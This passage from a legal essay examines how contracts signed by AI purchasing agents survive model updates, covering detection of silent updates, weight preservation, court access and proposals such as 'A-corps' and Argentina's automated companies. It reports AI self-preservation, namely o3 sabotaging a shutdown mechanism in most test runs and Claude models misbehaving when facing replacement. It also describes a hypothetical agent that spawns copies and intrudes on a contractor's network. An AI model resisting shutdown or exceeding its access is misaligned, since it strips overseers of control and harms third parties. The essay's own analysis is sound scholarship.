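Regular monitoring is more practical. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is nearly tied between two answers, because a very small change in the weights can change which answer it gives. They repeat those prompts and watch for a shift in the answers. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only a model's answers. They tried it on 131 services. A wholesaler that ran such a check every night would probably have known the date of the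 silent update in April, though not the name of the new version.

### Different answers from the same weights

Even with the March weights, one rerun would not show what the March model would have done. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the model accepts €0.55 in one run out of five, a single refusal is only weak evidence that it did not agree to that price.

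Even with the randomness removed, a model can give different answers to the same input, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A model's calculations involve billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of processor and on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. Mei and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which changing the serving software altered a model's outputs although the weights and settings stayed the same.

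An expert would therefore run the December offer many times and report how often the model accepts it. If the March model refused €0.55 in all 100 runs, its true acceptance rate is probably below 3 per cent. Besides the model's weights, the expert would need the wholesaler's log of the exact text the agent received in December, including the cardboard prices from its database, because a model that refuses €0.55 when cardboard is cheap may accept it when cardboard is expensive.

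### Which providers keep old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models and, from that date, models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave as its reasons safety (some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement), the wishes of users, research on past models and the possible welfare of the models themselves, but not legal disputes.

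This is a public statement of policy, addressed to nobody in particular. It doesn't give customers or litigants a right to use an old model, and its wording doesn't cover a version that a customer has fine-tuned privately. It also covers only the weights, and an expert could not fully reproduce the service of March 2026 without the serving software and any instructions the provider added.

Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model retired in January 2026, but paying users of the company's chat service can still use it and developers can request access. Someone in a dispute over a contract that Opus 3 signed could therefore apply to use it. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost grows with each one it serves. It still lists Sonnet 4, the model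 in the box example, as retired.

Other providers seem to have promised less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's first steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. In July 2026, campaigners led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, which could keep the model running for a dispute, but a firm would have to arrange this before knowing the model would be needed.

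Open models avoid the problem because a deployer can keep its own copy, including any fine-tuned version. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes open models as a category that never really retires. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Asking a court for the old model

If a provider has kept the weights, a litigant can ask a court to order access to them, but the request would face serious obstacles. In an American federal court, a party can demand documents and data from its opponent and subpoena them from outsiders. The court weighs the cost against what is at stake, and it can refuse or restrict a demand for trade secrets. A frontier model's weights are among its provider's most valuable secrets, and the box dispute concerns €22,500. Many other countries give litigants much weaker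 powers to obtain evidence.

A narrower request is more likely to succeed. The wholesaler could ask the provider to run the December offer through the old model 100 times, with an independent expert watching, and hand over only the answers. American courts already let experts inspect secret source code under strict conditions, so the idea is plausible. But a subpoena to someone outside the lawsuit normally covers only existing material, and the provider could object that it has no duty to restart a retired model to create new evidence. The wholesaler would be in a stronger position if its contract with the provider had given it the right to such a test for, say, four years after the model's retirement.

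### Duties to keep records

The UN model law doesn't require anyone to keep or disclose records. Article 9 leaves in place any such duty under other laws, and any penalty for false or incomplete information. UNCITRAL's guide says those laws might cover who deployed the system, whether a person is dealing with a machine, how the system operated (including its logs), and malfunctions such as data breaches. It also says the parties may be unable to get some of this information if it is protected and an outside company runs the system. The guide leaves the burden of proof under article 8 to national law. Usually the party that relies on an exception must prove it, so a wholesaler without logs would probably struggle to show that €5.50 was unexpected.

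Other laws impose some duties to keep records, but few would help here. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but buying cardboard isn't a high-risk use, and six months would be too short anyway. Ordinary business law sets longer periods. German merchants, for example, must keep their commercial letters for six years, which should cover the acceptance itself but not necessarily the text the model received or the name of the model. In the United States, a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for deleting logs. That duty would bind the wholesaler once the supplier objected to the unpaid invoices, but it would not normally bind a provider that had no part in the dispute.

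### The records that would settle the box case

| Record | Who makes it, and when | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| The contract, with each firm's public key in an annex | Both firms, 1 March | Which key belongs to which firm |
| The offer and acceptance at €0.55, signed and time-stamped | Both agents, 1 December | That the wholesaler's agent agreed, when, and to what price |
| The full text the wholesaler's model received, with a digest sent to the supplier that day | Wholesaler, 1 December | What instructions and information the agent had, including any price limit |
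| The model name the provider reported, the fine-tuning record and the provider's usage file | Wholesaler and provider, monthly and after each change | Which version ran, if the court trusts the provider |
| Each model's answers to a fixed set of offers | Wholesaler, before and after each change | Whether the March model usually refused €0.55 |

The supplier needs only the contract and the signed exchange to claim the higher price. The other records are for disputes about authority, mistake or the provider's responsibility.

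The test answers are the nearest substitute for the old weights. The wholesaler could offer its March model every whole-cent price from €0.40 to €0.70, 100 times each, for a total of 3,100 requests, and repeat the test at a few different cardboard prices. It doesn't need to know in advance which price will cause trouble. But it has to run the test while the model is still available, which for a wholesaler using Sonnet 4 meant within the 62 days between Anthropic's notice and the model's retirement.

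## Could the AI agent be the contracting party itself?

An AI agent cannot be a contracting party under current law, because software is not a legal person. Legislatures could change this, and several scholars and at least one government have proposed ways to do so. If the buyer of the boxes were a legal entity run by an AI agent, the buyer in December would by definition be the same as the buyer in March, even if the model's weights had changed. Most of the proposals reach this result by tying the software to a company or an entry in a register, rather than treating the model itself as a person.

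### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, contains the most detailed proposal. It opens with a hypothetical accident in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the home internet connection. The app's agent, a future version of Claude, starts 17 copies of itself, which consult a service built on a GPT model, a cluster of small Qwen models, the household's Alexa and a network-mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the home because its network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen copies no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

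Thin identity ties an AI's act to a human principal. Investigators could use it here to find whoever sent the mysterious Claude. Know-your-agent schemes have the same purpose, and the box supplier needs little more than this link to know whom to invoice.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. A court may sometimes hold Walmart liable, but it must also be able to hold the employee liable, because he knows his plans and can choose not to carry them out. Similarly, an AI agent's owner may take every reasonable care and still be unable to predict every decision the agent makes.

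Penalties aimed at the AI itself require thick identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues explain why with two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, who count as one agent or two depending on how their goals are arranged. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so a court must tell the twins apart. But if both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and pass her money to Betty, so a court has to treat them as one.

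Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent that tries another route when one is blocked or expensive will also react when a fine makes a route expensive, whether or not it is conscious. Their claim is only about behaviour, which is their answer to the objection that software has no goals, fears or desires for a penalty to frustrate. They have put a simulation online in which language models face changing legal penalties. A simulation shows that a model can take a stated penalty into account, but not that it will do so months into a real task.

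### Why the weights are a poor unit

Counting one agent for each set of weights can give too few agents or too many. Two Claude instances with identical weights may compete for the same budget if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, while models from different companies can work towards one aim. Some instances last a few seconds and others last for years. Someone who copies an agent can copy its weights alone, or its instructions and whole conversation as well, and it isn't clear which copy continues the original. No one can yet determine an agent's goals from its weights.

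Gradual replacement is the problem that best fits the box contract. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left, and the question is whether it is still the same ship. The wholesaler's agent got a successor model in June and fine-tuning in September. If someone had also rewritten its instructions and cleared its old notes by December, only the signing key would be left from March. The agent would count as new from June if its identity depended on its weights, but only from the day the notes were cleared if it depended on memory.

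Arbel and colleagues borrow from John Locke, who held that what makes someone the same person is psychological, not physical. In their version, beliefs and goals belong to one agent if they work together to produce its actions. They admit this does not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

The choice of unit also has practical effects outside the courts. Arbel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models can reassure an AI that resists shutdown only if the weights are what it is trying to preserve. If its goals depend on one conversation, or on a group of instances working together, saving the weights does not preserve what those goals depend on.

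### The A-corp

Their solution, an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, avoids having to count. It would be a company that humans own and AIs run, and it could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

An act would legally count as an A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The human owner would give the main private key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as a right to spend up to $100. A public register would hold the matching public keys and could also list the limits, so that an order above a limit would fail the check.

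An A-corp would work like a know-your-agent credential, except that the credential leads to a separate person who is bound, while the A-corp would itself be the buyer. The AIs inside it would have no legal existence of their own, so the A-corp could not object that one of them had exceeded its role. Changing the weights would be like changing the staff at an ordinary company, which remains the same company even after every employee has left.

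Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary use of A-corps would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some traders prefer not to know who is on the other side. They would eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant public-facing acts, and require businesses to check the certificates. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

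Wyoming and Tennessee already go part of the way by recognising "decentralised autonomous organisations", whose members can let software rules on a shared ledger manage the business. Arbel and colleagues take these statutes as a precedent for replacing human managers with secure software, but they reject the shared ledger, which was designed for anonymity, because they want owners to be named. Delaware, by contrast, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings.

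### Would its goals hold together?

The A-corp provides thin identity because its acts can be traced to disclosed owners. Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps would develop thick identity on their own.

The argument is that an agent needs scarce resources for almost any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If AIs can hold resources only through A-corps, a court that takes an A-corp's money makes its managers' goals harder to reach. The AI with the main key therefore has a reason to guard it. It will give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals and narrow ones to the rest, as a company's founders give a stock clerk less authority than a partner. The Istanbul agent might let the Copenhagen agent book a taxi to the airport but not a flight.

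Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, but market selection is supposed to correct for this. Arbel and colleagues write that "A-corps create markets for personal identity". An A-corp whose AIs have conflicting goals will waste money, lose business and eventually be unable to pay for computing power, so the survivors will tend to be those with coherent goals. Outsiders don't need to know how many AIs are involved or what their goals are.

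This is a prediction about entities that do not yet exist, and model changes are a serious problem for it. The argument's premise is that the key changes hands when its holder decides to share it. But in June the provider retired the wholesaler's model, and whoever connected the successor gave it the key. If the provider had rerouted requests automatically, nobody inside the company would have made any choice. Even if the March model had never shared the key, that would not have affected what the December model did with it.

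Selection has a similar weakness. A business may need years to show that it is well run, and providers often retire a model before then. An A-corp that has traded successfully for three years has probably had at least two managing models, so its record is mainly evidence about the earlier ones. A rich owner can also keep a badly run A-corp alive by topping up its account. An agent whose only task is to secure boxes by Friday also has little to lose if the A-corp fails in the summer.

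The available experiments don't settle whether models' goals are stable enough for penalties to affect what they do. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies, which would make it easier for copies to share an A-corp. But if one word in a prompt changes how hard a model resists, its goals may be too unstable for a penalty months away to influence.

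A better test would be to give groups of agents a shared budget, replace the managing model halfway through, and measure whether the spending still served the same aims. Anthropic's office market suggests that at least prices would change.

Selection also harms creditors. An A-corp that fails leaves unpaid bills, and the box supplier might hold one of them. Arbel and colleagues concede that managers will make mistakes and that AIs may not know their own goals any better than people know theirs. But they present failure mainly as the process that removes badly organised A-corps, and say less about the creditors who lose money.

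The case for a register of A-corps doesn't depend on any of this. A supplier would still benefit from knowing which company had signed and who owned it, even if the company's goals changed with every new model.

### Electronic persons and companies without members

Proposals to give machines a legal status predate language-model agents. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and an individual registration number for each robot. It was not legally binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

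The registration number would suit a robot fairly well, because it could stay with the robot's body when a technician installs new software. A purchasing agent has no body, so whether its number still applied after the events of June would depend on what the number referred to.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that no new status was necessary because a limited liability company could be used instead. The owners of this kind of American company, called members, can write almost any rules for how it makes decisions. A founder sets up the company, signs an operating agreement that commits it to following software's decisions, transfers money to the company and then resigns as its only member. Under the uniform state act on these companies, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override that rule. Critics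 doubt that a court would accept a company with no members. A founder who stays on as a member avoids this problem and can still promise to follow the software's decisions.

Bayern's company would survive any change of weights, but its agreement has to specify which software is in charge. If the agreement had named Claude Sonnet 4, the company would have had no decision-maker after 15 June 2026, and with no members left, nobody would clearly have had the power to amend the agreement. Naming "the provider's latest model" would avoid this problem but let the provider choose which model runs the company.

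Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in 2018 that companies run by algorithms would mainly be useful for crime and could register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could require companies to register properly before selling in their markets or buying computing power. This could be effective against a business that needs American customers, but less so against a fraudster who only needs a server for a week.

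### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would create "automated companies" run by AI agents. The bill is part of a wider reform that would replace the company law in force since 1972 (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). President Javier Milei defended the idea in the Financial Times. Days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

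Arbel and colleagues replied to both men in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They agree with Milei that such companies should exist. In response to Harari, they argue that AI agents are entering these systems anyway, so it is better to have them act under registered names with assets a court can seize. But they call the bill's main safeguard "a label, not a leash". Article 14 requires an automated company to declare its automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its own assets for harm its agents cause. They argue that without a register of keys or disclosure of owners, a victim may be unable to find out which company's agents were responsible.

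Argentina's plan for AI-run companies, nicknamed the "non-human corporation", still requires humans. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) describes limited liability and tax breaks. Both reports can be right if the promoter who sets up the company has unlimited liability and later investors have limited liability.

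The government has since retreated further. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced in August that the text would require a responsible person, ruling out a company with no human involvement. Bullrich spoke of human beings taking responsibility, but she also said that the company's governing body would need at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so if that is enough, a supplier to an automated company might find that the company responsible for it has equally little money.

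The bill was still before a Senate committee on 20 August, and *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) described it as a proposal on 2 October. If Congress passes it, an automated company that bought boxes would remain the buyer even if its model changed, as an ordinary company would.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have instead legislated against legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024.

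These laws prevent the box agent from becoming a party itself. They probably don't prevent an A-corp or a company of Bayern's type that still has a human member, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI that makes its decisions. It is less clear whether they allow a company with no members, since a judge could regard it as AI personhood under another name. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop an AI system from serving as a company's director or manager, which would rule out the A-corp's central feature.

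A law could also impose duties on AI agents without making them persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, proposes treating them as "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights. A court could then find that an AI agent itself had broken a law, without asking whether a human who did the same would have broken it. This is useful for rules against fraud or price-fixing, but it would not make the agent a buyer, because a buyer needs a right to the boxes as well as a duty to pay.

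Treating the AI agent as the contracting party would also leave open how many actors there are. O'Keefe expects that courts may need rules on when several instances of the same or similar models are a single actor. If the March model had broken a law, a court would still have to decide whether its successor was responsible.

### Humans the law can reach

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* summarizes economist Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Non-human legal persons have existed for two thousand years, from Roman associations to modern corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. By contrast, an AI agent acts without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible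 post. Personhood alone would let a claimant sue the agent, but it would not provide a representative to answer the lawsuit, assets to pay the claim or a way to stop the agent.

Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into three groups: those built and deployed by the same firm, those with a separate developer and deployer who are both known, and those with nobody identifiable behind them. She then tests five existing bodies of law, including agency law, product liability and negligence, and finds that all five fail when nobody is identifiable. The box agent has a known provider and a known deployer, so on her account the supplier doesn't need a new kind of legal person to sue.

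An A-corp would be more than legal personhood alone, because it would have disclosed owners, property and keys that someone can cancel. But a shareholder usually doesn't run the company, may know nothing about a particular deal and is not normally answerable for it. In an ordinary company, a judge can question the director who approved the deal and disqualify her if she acted dishonestly. In an A-corp, an AI would be the director, and its model might be retired by the time of a trial. Rajagopalan's objection is persuasive on this point, and a statute could meet it by requiring a named human director.

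Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and a power to suspend the agent. Arbel and colleagues also want registration, identification and verification. The two proposals differ on whether a registered agent should be a party in its own right, with its own limited funds. Registering an agent need not make it liable instead of its owner in every dispute, just as registering a ship doesn't.

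### The box contract with an A-corp as buyer

Suppose a state had passed an A-corp statute, and in February the wholesaler set up an A-corp with €6,000 of its own. The A-corp buys boxes from the supplier and passes them on to the wholesaler at cost. On 1 March it signs the 24-month contract, and the wholesaler signs nothing.

| Event | The wholesaler is the buyer | The A-corp is the buyer |
|---|---|---|
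| A successor model takes over in June | The wholesaler stays bound; a court must attribute the December acceptance to it separately | The A-corp stays bound; the December acceptance counts if it carries the certificate |
| The agent accepts €0.55 despite a €0.50 limit | The result depends largely on what the supplier could reasonably believe | A limit in the register makes the acceptance fail the check; a hidden limit is no defence |
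| The wholesaler is a sole trader and dies in October | It is unclear whether the December acceptance binds the estate | The A-corp continues, and the heirs inherit the wholesaler's stake in it |
| The agent accepts €5.50 by mistake | The law of mistake applies | The law of mistake applies |
| The buyer runs out of money | The supplier can claim against everything the wholesaler owns | The supplier can normally claim only against what the A-corp owns |

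The A-corp remains the party when its model changes, so nobody has to argue about who was using the agent or whether its authority outlasted the old model. The rule may be stricter than present law about stolen keys. A thief's order isn't the wholesaler's act today, but Arbel and colleagues treat an act with a valid certificate as the A-corp's, so the A-corp could have to pay for the thief's boxes unless a statute made an exception.

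The last row matters most to the supplier. After the price rises to €0.55, the wholesaler keeps paying its A-corp only €4,000 a month. The A-corp pays the other €1,500 from its own €6,000, which runs out after four months. It then defaults with 11 months and 110,000 boxes left on the contract. If the supplier can sell those boxes elsewhere for €0.40, it loses €0.15 on each, or €16,500 in total. The supplier cannot normally recover that from the wholesaler, which is now free to buy its boxes from someone else.

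The wholesaler's side has paid €6,000 of the €22,500 that the new price was worth. If the new model had bargained the price down to €0.35, the wholesaler would have kept the whole saving. A deployer that keeps the gains and can avoid most of the losses has less reason to test a new model before letting it sign contracts.

Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company, making its owners pay its debts, for example when they mixed its money with their own or used the company to commit fraud. Robert Thompson's 1991 survey of American cases found that courts did so in roughly 40 per cent of them, and somewhat more often for contract claims than for injury claims. People tend to bring only the cases they have some hope of winning, so the figure is weak evidence of an ordinary unpaid supplier's chances.

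Thin funding alone may not be enough to make a company's owner personally liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was injured by a New York taxi from a fleet that Carlton had split among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable merely because each company had so little. A wholesaler could likewise set up a separate A-corp for each supplier. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees, capital requirements and internal inconvenience to discourage this, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But Carlton ran ten companies, and an AI agent could handle most of the paperwork for a hundred.

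Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that making an owner pay does not deter harm the owner could not have prevented. That is reasonable for the internet accident, but the wholesaler could have prevented the December deal by putting a price limit in the register. Arbel and colleagues are open to making veil-piercing easier, or to unlimited liability, if experience shows a need.

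In the meantime the supplier would have to protect itself. It could ask for payment before delivery, a deposit or proof of insurance. It could also check how much money the A-corp has, though the owner might withdraw it the next day unless the statute forbade that. The simplest protection is a guarantee, in which the wholesaler promises to pay if its A-corp does not. The supplier could then sue the wholesaler for the full price, as it can today without an A-corp.
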